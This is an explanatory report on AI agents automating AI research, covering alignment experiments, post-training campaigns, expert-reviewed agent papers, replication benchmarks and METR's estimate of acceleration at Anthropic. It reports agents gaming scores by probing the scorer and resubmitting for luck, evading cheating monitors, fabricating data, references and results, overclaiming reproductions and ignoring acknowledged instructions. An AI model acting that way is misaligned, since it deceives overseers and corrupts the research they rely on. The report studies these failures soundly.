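The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have worked 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. They were also adapting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test part of the search. The 97% is therefore not a held-out test result.

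The agents also cheated in ways that nobody on the team had predicted. One agent used the scoring system to work out correct answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose or fell. In another case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next batch. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

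The fairest test was to try the methods on other tasks. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, which was still twice the human result for coding. The second-best recovered 75% in maths but made the student model worse at coding.

One of the methods was less successful at production scale. When the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment, so the method that recovered 97% may never have been tested at this scale. The team suspects that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak, and notes that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features specific to the data and models they were developed on.

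People defined the score and chose the problem, which Anthropic describes as "unusually well-suited to automation". They also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps also made them less effective.

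### Reducing ten alignment failures

A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

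For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote the code. Another Claude model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Training the target model with the method was then limited to about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

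The score was the share of the safety gap that training closed. For example, training that raises a model's rate of honest behaviour from 40% of test cases to 85% closes three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, though the ordinary average would be 53%. The system also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

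According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also outperformed the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. This is stronger evidence than the April result because Chen and colleagues gave the agents no access to the held-out data.

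The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers could not test their ideas and revise them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 methods for each failure, compared with around four human ideas, so the agents had far more chances to get a high score by luck. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, and six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. The best entries on each side were much closer, with Anthropic putting the agents' lead at 20%. Chen and colleagues don't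 treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest agents could search for promising methods and people could then refine them.

They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. The agents may still have needed human ideas, because every run began with a review of published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique.

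A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. The figure counts only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to hide it.

Another trial comes closer to AI building its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

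The result is impressive but narrow. The same kind of simulated conversation guided the search and measured the outcome, so Sonnet 5 was preparing the model for the test. The trial covered ten problems, and Anthropic's full alignment training has to deal with many more. The trial also didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

### Post-training a larger model

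Most of these experiments used models small enough to train in an hour or two. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tried the same approach on Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion weights, which makes experiments far more expensive. They entered their system in a public competition to make the model better at solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives examples of a hidden rule, which the model has to work out and apply.

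People built and checked a setup for training and testing the model. The system then ran four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. In each round, eight agents started from fresh copies of the same setup. One repeated the standard training to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent summarised the results, and a supervising agent used the summary to write instructions for the next round.

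The system had two scores to go by, an internal development score and the competition's public leaderboard:

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents focused on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area. Accuracy on those puzzles rose from about 65% to as much as 82%, and the internal score reached a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When the agents instead gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score for those puzzles fell but the leaderboard score did not. The supervising agent concluded that the internal score was no longer a reliable guide. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

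Shi and colleagues see this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. However, people had already written permanent instructions for the supervising agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch for a gap between them. The agents themselves found out which puzzles caused the gap and tested that explanation. This is useful research work, but it depended on having a better score to compare with, because round 3 would have looked like a breakthrough on the internal score alone.

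The system's final leaderboard score was 0.86, which put it eighth out of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026. The top human entry scored 0.87. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, published after the competition, notes that scores could move by a few points when someone submitted the same entry again. Both the 0.01 gap and the system's gain in its last round are therefore weak evidence of a real difference in quality. The leaderboard score also guided the search, so it was not a held-out test. The organisers used a separate private leaderboard for the final results.

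The rules also limited entrants to submitting an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the original model, which takes much less work to train than the full model. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once. They have since used the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but there were no human entries to compare, so those runs show only that the process can run at that size.

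Other researchers are automating post-training on smaller models. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported a system that beat earlier automated systems on a fixed set of benchmarks across four base models. It brought one of these models close to the coding score of the developer's own post-trained version.

### What people contributed

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who defined success | Who checked the outcome | Main result |
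|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People set the theme and picked three of about 40 AI-written ideas | The workshop and its reviewers | Workshop reviewers and the team | One of three papers passed |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic's researchers | A scoring program, then the researchers | 97% of the gap recovered, against 23% for two people |
| Ten alignment failures | Anthropic's researchers | The researchers, using existing benchmarks | Scoring programs, with a held-out benchmark | 26% to 96% of the safety gap closed |
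| A-Evolve-Training | The competition's organisers | The competition's organisers | The public leaderboard | 0.86, against 0.87 for the top human entry |

These projects show that agents can carry out AI research from the first idea to a tested result when someone gives them a measurable objective. The agents outperformed people in two of the three projects with a numerical target, though not under equal conditions. In the third, they came close to the top human entry. The AI Scientist had the weakest result and the vaguest goal, which was to write a good paper. It also ran on the oldest models, so the vague goal may not be the main reason for the weak result.

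In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) left more of the choice to AI, telling a coding agent only to look for societal problems that it could study with open data. The agent wrote its own questions, picked one, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. Fujimura reported all five runs instead of selecting the best. AI reviewers, with no human experts involved, placed the papers at or near workshop level.

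A sentence or two of instructions appeared to strongly influence what the agent studied. During development, Fujimura set the field to computer science and limited the storage the agent could use. In one of those runs, seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage or caching, so it seemed to be taking its topics from its own working conditions. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether AI can judge which questions are worth pursuing.

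Creating a measurable objective also takes work. Wen and colleagues worked hard to remove shortcuts from their tasks, but the agents still found new ones. The researchers expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

Many important questions have no such evaluation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then trust an unsafe system, even if the agents hadn't tried to deceive them. Success on ten benchmarks does little to rule out this risk. A Princeton-led team has instead tested agents on open-ended research questions.

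## Expert review and replication tests of AI-run research

Open research questions have no score to maximise, so someone has to judge the answers. Conference reviewers can do this, but they may have only a few hours for a paper and know little about its subject. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the judges were researchers who had already spent months on the same question.

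In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the main question of an unpublished paper and works on it without access to that paper. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Since their answer isn't public, the agent can't find it online or have learned it in training.

### Two questions and six days

The Princeton-led team used two papers that their authors had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. One was about whether a chatbot's personality can be broken down into separate traits, which researchers could measure and control by changing the model's weights.

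The other called for an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. For example, a hospital's model may make worse predictions when it is used on a different group of patients from the one it was trained on, but the hospital won't know until it learns their outcomes. The alarm should go off in that case, but not if the data merely arrive in different units.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing credits, web access and six days, including a one-day extension. It could also have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools and by a second agent that saw only the finished paper. The original authors helped set the budgets and wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

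The expert reviewers rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the alarm paper 1, the lowest possible score. Africa objected that the agent had apparently picked its five main traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting typical words. An agent that trains a model on cheerful text and then counts cheerful words is almost bound to conclude that the training worked.

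The other agent tried several warning signs from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such sign existed. Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's substitute alarm closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 at telling harmful changes from harmless ones in artificial data, but only 0.60 in real data.

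### What went wrong

Both agents began with sensible ideas, which the reviewers found similar to their own early approaches, but abandoned them too easily. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours, when a quick test gave some encouraging results. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Its tests were small and relied on artificial changes to the data.

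Small tests often miss real effects. If a quick test has a 40% chance of detecting an idea that works, an agent that tests each idea once will discard a working idea 60% of the time. Both agents also started with their most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

Both agents had the resources to do better. The personality agent used just over a third of its model budget and the alarm agent about 40%, although both could check how much was left and were encouraged to spend it. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are poor at judging how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly.

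The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, including the hand-picked traits. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more honest but did not fix the experiments. The most serious objections appeared in long lists of minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

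If AI reviewers can reliably recognise weak research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards when training research agents. These two papers can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times. SoundnessBench and TASTE, two benchmarks of research judgement, test this ability more directly.

After many rejections, the agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither started again with a new approach, as a human researcher might have. They could have given the question to a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but rarely did. The alarm agent instead changed its goal and argued that nobody could build the alarm from the model's internal signals. The set-up may have encouraged this, since each agent had to deliver a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing.

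The agents also ignored instructions they had acknowledged. The team set a minimum time for exploration because agents in pilot runs had committed to an approach too soon, but this made little difference. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Only one agent used its credit for the best outside review tool. Kirgis and colleagues think part of the problem is that long-running agents periodically condense their record of earlier work and lose track of some instructions.

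The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a helper agent made up or misreported results, but the main agent caught the problem each time.

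### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is a fair criticism only if the agent should have been making the same point. Bias may have lowered the scores, but it is less likely to fully explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections.

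The evaluation compares the agents with the standard of a top conference. It didn't give human researchers the same six days, so it doesn't measure how fast the agents work relative to people. The original authors spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power, so a good researcher might also have failed to produce an acceptable paper in a week.

A fault in the OpenClaw harness crashed sessions, and the team's repair reset the alarm agent 14 times and the personality agent five times, erasing some working memory each time. To see whether the harness was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset, but it also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing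 the paper.

The failures therefore aren't specific to one model or harness, at least for this question. A harness designed for research might still do better. In the survey before the experiment, 11 of 12 collaborators thought a stronger harness would or might prevent agents from falling short of even a moderate standard.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and that these views could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews and survey answers so that others can check their conclusions, but withheld the detailed logs for the project whose human-written paper was still unpublished.

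The co-authors also disagree about the cause of the failures. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or fixation on an early conclusion. The cause affects how quickly developers could fix the problem. For example, a harness that forces a fresh start might help with fixation, but it wouldn't help an agent that lacks creativity.

The team plans to test more papers and newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. It could not use Fable 5 as a research agent in this round because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Even a larger study would not settle how much frontier AI development depends on questions like these. Companies may be able to make substantial progress by improving measurable scores.

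### Reproducing a published result

The agents in the shadow evaluation supplied code to reproduce the results in their papers, but the reviewers still rejected both papers. Reproducing a result, producing a paper and producing a sound finding are different achievements. An agent reproduces a result when it arrives at a number that somebody has already published, and it produces a paper when it writes a complete manuscript, whether or not the manuscript convinces reviewers. To produce a sound finding, it needs evidence that supports its conclusion.

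The AI Scientist's workshop paper passed review even though its training and test data overlapped. Rerunning the same code on the same data could reproduce the paper's numbers, but it would not make the conclusion any better supported.

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. In its hardest version, an agent receives a paper's code and data, with no instructions beyond the included README file. It must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group of patients had the highest median on some measure.

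The best agents now solve nearly all of these tasks. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the logs of high-scoring agents and found 15 errors in the benchmark. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a results file already in the folder. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100% and the next four missed one task each. The top agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields that the original benchmark didn't cover, such as physics and engineering.

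Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial in which five people reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes without. Attempts without an agent took about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 attempts reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. The five participants were members of the research team. The trial had no independently verified answers, so it measured speed but not correctness.

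CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code someone had already run successfully. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) dropped that condition and chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it fixed in advance one central result and how closely an agent had to match it. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code from the paper's description. In a task similar to the last one, *PaperBench* (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers and graded their attempts with scoring guides that the papers' authors had approved.

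Some of the failures in RECLAIM resemble those in the shadow evaluation. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average. In 63 of 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also misjudged their own success. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but an AI auditor that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only ten. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, claimed 19, but the auditor confirmed 27.

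The gap between CORE-Bench and RECLAIM partly reflects the choice of models. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so their figures don't measure the best that AI could do. They also had no human reproductions to compare with, and some failures may come from ordinary variation between runs or from mistakes in the papers.

### Producing a convincing paper

Reviewers who see only a manuscript can't tell whether the experiments happened as described. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, using a system called ResearchArena. Three commercial coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on Moonshot AI's K2.5.

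An AI reviewer developed at Stanford scored the papers using only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers inspected the papers and files themselves.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
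| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

On the manuscripts alone, Claude Code scored slightly higher than the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. But the Stanford reviewer hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' scores for the same papers had a gap of 1.52.

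The drop in scores when reviewers could see the code is weaker evidence than it looks, because different reviewers gave the two sets of scores. Zhang and colleagues also didn't have any human papers reviewed with their code, and those might have lost points too. The mismatches are more convincing because the researchers checked them by hand. Some papers reported numbers that were not in the output files, or comparisons with methods that the agent had never run.

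Codex rarely made things up, but it often presented its work as a pilot study and tested too little to support a general conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues reran eight topics with Codex on faster chips, its scores did not consistently improve. They judged that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) tested six automated research systems on eight papers that won awards in 2025 at ICML, another leading AI conference. The systems received a specification of each paper's hypotheses, experimental design, measures of success and main findings, and had to write a complete paper from it. Despite the benchmark's name, they did not have to rerun the original experiments or match their numbers.

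The systems produced 45 manuscripts, of which eight were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the other 37. Human experts then wrote three reviews of each accepted paper and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of those reviews.

One of the systems, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments, yet the human experts rated its papers slightly higher than those of its rivals, though they saw only a few. Since the specifications included the main findings, a system could write a plausible results section without doing any research. Gaddipati and colleagues used systems built on older models, such as GPT-4o, so the 59% is weak evidence of how often current agents fabricate claims.

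### When the honest answer is that the task can't be done

Some fabrication happens because an agent can't do what the user asked and doesn't admit it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 scenarios in which admitting failure is the only correct response. In one, an agent had to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file had only column headings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, invented readings for four machines and issued a maintenance schedule.

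Yang and colleagues ran seven models on each of 33 scenarios and found what they call integrity problems in 34.2% of the 231 runs. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. The 34.2% also includes about 43 runs in which the work was incomplete or used poor methods but the annotators found no misconduct. Claude had one case of explicit misconduct, and Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12.

The type of scenario mattered as much as the model. No model used the test data improperly or reported only favourable results, so the models seem to have learned some well-known rules of data analysis. But when data were missing, all seven made some up, though some disclosed it.

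The wording of the instructions strongly affected whether agents disclosed that they had made up data. When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed agents to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the agents made up data just as often. These rates don't show how common fabrication is in ordinary research, because the scenarios leave no honest way to complete the task. In the shadow evaluation, the agents could complete the task honestly by reporting negative results, and they did.

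## Records from inside AI companies

In the shadow evaluation, agents had to take a research question from start to finish. Researchers at frontier companies mostly give agents one piece of a project at a time instead, check the result and decide what to do next. Only the companies can see how well this works, but in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on it, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

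### How much code Claude writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its main codebase. Anthropic reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The opening of the same essay gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, which would be a slightly higher bar because output had begun to climb in 2025.)

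The 80% figure is probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generates. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that estimate also counts scripts and experimental code.

Together, the two figures suggest that much of Claude's code adds to what engineers used to write rather than replacing it. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, at least 640 of them written by Claude. Even if Claude now writes all 100 lines the engineer used to write, at least 540 of its lines are additional.

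Some of the additional code does useful work that people would not have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic probably would not have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not save four years of research time.

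Code volume has also grown sharply outside the AI companies. GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 the weekly rate had reached 275 million, or about 14 billion a year. This probably doesn't mean that the world's programmers now achieve 14 times as much. Anthropic likewise says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

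### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026), at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise implies for research by applying standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

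A calculation from the discussion of Kwa's post shows why the figure is hard to interpret. If coding took up half the time spent on each piece of work, then by Amdahl's law instant coding would only double the amount of work engineers finish, and therefore the amount of code they merge. To merge eight times as much code, they would need to have spent at least seven eighths of their time coding before the speedup.

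Few engineers ever did, so something else must have changed. Claude may use more lines for the same job, or people may now ask for code they once thought wasn't worth the effort. Either would raise the line count far more than research output. Claude may also have taken over much of the planning and debugging, which would be a real gain, but we can't distinguish these explanations from a line count. Another possibility, raised by one participant in the discussion, is that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas while good ones turn up about as often as before.

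### How often Claude succeeds

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code does what its staff ask. Another Claude model reads the record of a session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

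In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

The judge may miss the same mistakes as the agent, as models often do when they grade work like their own. The success rate also depends on what users notice, because an engineer who overlooks a mistake doesn't correct it, and the session may then count as a success. Engineers who have come to trust Claude may check less carefully. But a lenient judge would inflate every month's figure, so leniency alone can't explain a 50-point rise unless the judge changed too. A change in the mix of tasks is harder to rule out as an explanation. Anthropic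 acknowledges that the mix affects the success rate in the short term, and engineers have presumably learned which problems are worth giving to Claude.

Evidence about the quality of the code is more mixed. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Claude now also reviews proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website, but this figure doesn't measure false alarms.

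### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by the following September. On 6 September 2026, it said it had met the goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

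The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it may receive. An agent that completes half of its three-day tasks unaided could meet the definition, and so could one that completes nine in ten with a researcher correcting it every hour. The second agent saves far less of the researcher's time. A company could report the same success rate for unaided work and closely supervised work, so a success rate is much more informative when reported with the number of times a person stepped in.

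OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organisation runs 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that the figure measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they discover. One agent running around the clock would count as three workdays. An agent that fails to solve a problem adds as much as one that solves it after running for the same time, and the figure would fall if a faster model finished the same jobs in half the time.

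OpenAI's researchers are also contributing code faster and running more experiments. But a company that gives each researcher twice as many chips can expect more experiments even if AI contributes nothing. To separate AI's effect from that of extra chips, OpenAI would have to show that the number of useful results had grown faster than the computing power behind them. Counting experiments would not be enough, since the agents in the shadow evaluation ran hundreds of them and the experts still rejected both papers.

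OpenAI says only that these figures fit many employees' impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Code, running time and experiments all go into making a better model, but they don't measure how much models are improving. METR examined that improvement directly and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

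METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

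Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR still got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models and relied on the company's scores for them.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR plotted the scores over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025.

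| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained about as much in one year as they would previously have gained in two. The overall judgement compares Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks in October 2026 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It is based partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Most of the team, but not everyone, agreed with the judgement.

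### How firm the factor of two is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that it doesn't cover the choice of models, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. Suppose one model raises the average score on an easy test from 80% to 90%, and its successor raises the score on a hard test from 10% to 20%. Which gain is larger depends on how far apart the index places the two tests. If the index places hard tasks far apart, recent models appear to be improving faster.

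The estimated speed-up also depends on the pace in the earlier period. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was closer to 14 points a year, the factor would be only about 1.4. METR lists a slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

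This may partly explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. If an index usually rises by 10 points a year and an exceptionally good model adds a one-time extra 10 points, the index rises by 20 points that year, as it would if the rate of progress had permanently doubled. Telling the two apart requires results from later models.

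METR had scores for unreleased models because Anthropic shared data on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the explanation that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in the trend. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. They also raised the estimate, which had been about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

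The index also shares two limits with METR's time horizons, whichever way METR analyses it. It covers only tasks with checkable answers, and hard tests are running out, since models now score near the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra progress and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old rate, the same share means that each year AI adds just under three months of progress at the old rate.

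EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the 80% is a subjective estimate for which METR had no decisive evidence. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training, but hiring, new training methods or luck could still explain it instead of AI. METR thinks that such factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

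Anthropic's staff disagree on how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated their own speed-up.

New training methods have sped up progress before. Epoch AI found that capabilities across the industry had accelerated compared with the trend since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's earlier period, so they don't easily explain a change after October 2025. Still, they show that a new method can produce a speed-up this large without AI doing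 any of the research.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described some early signs that it might soon. The speed-up at Anthropic therefore seems to come mainly from people working faster with AI, which falls well short of recursive self-improvement.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its summary that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. It had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing information.

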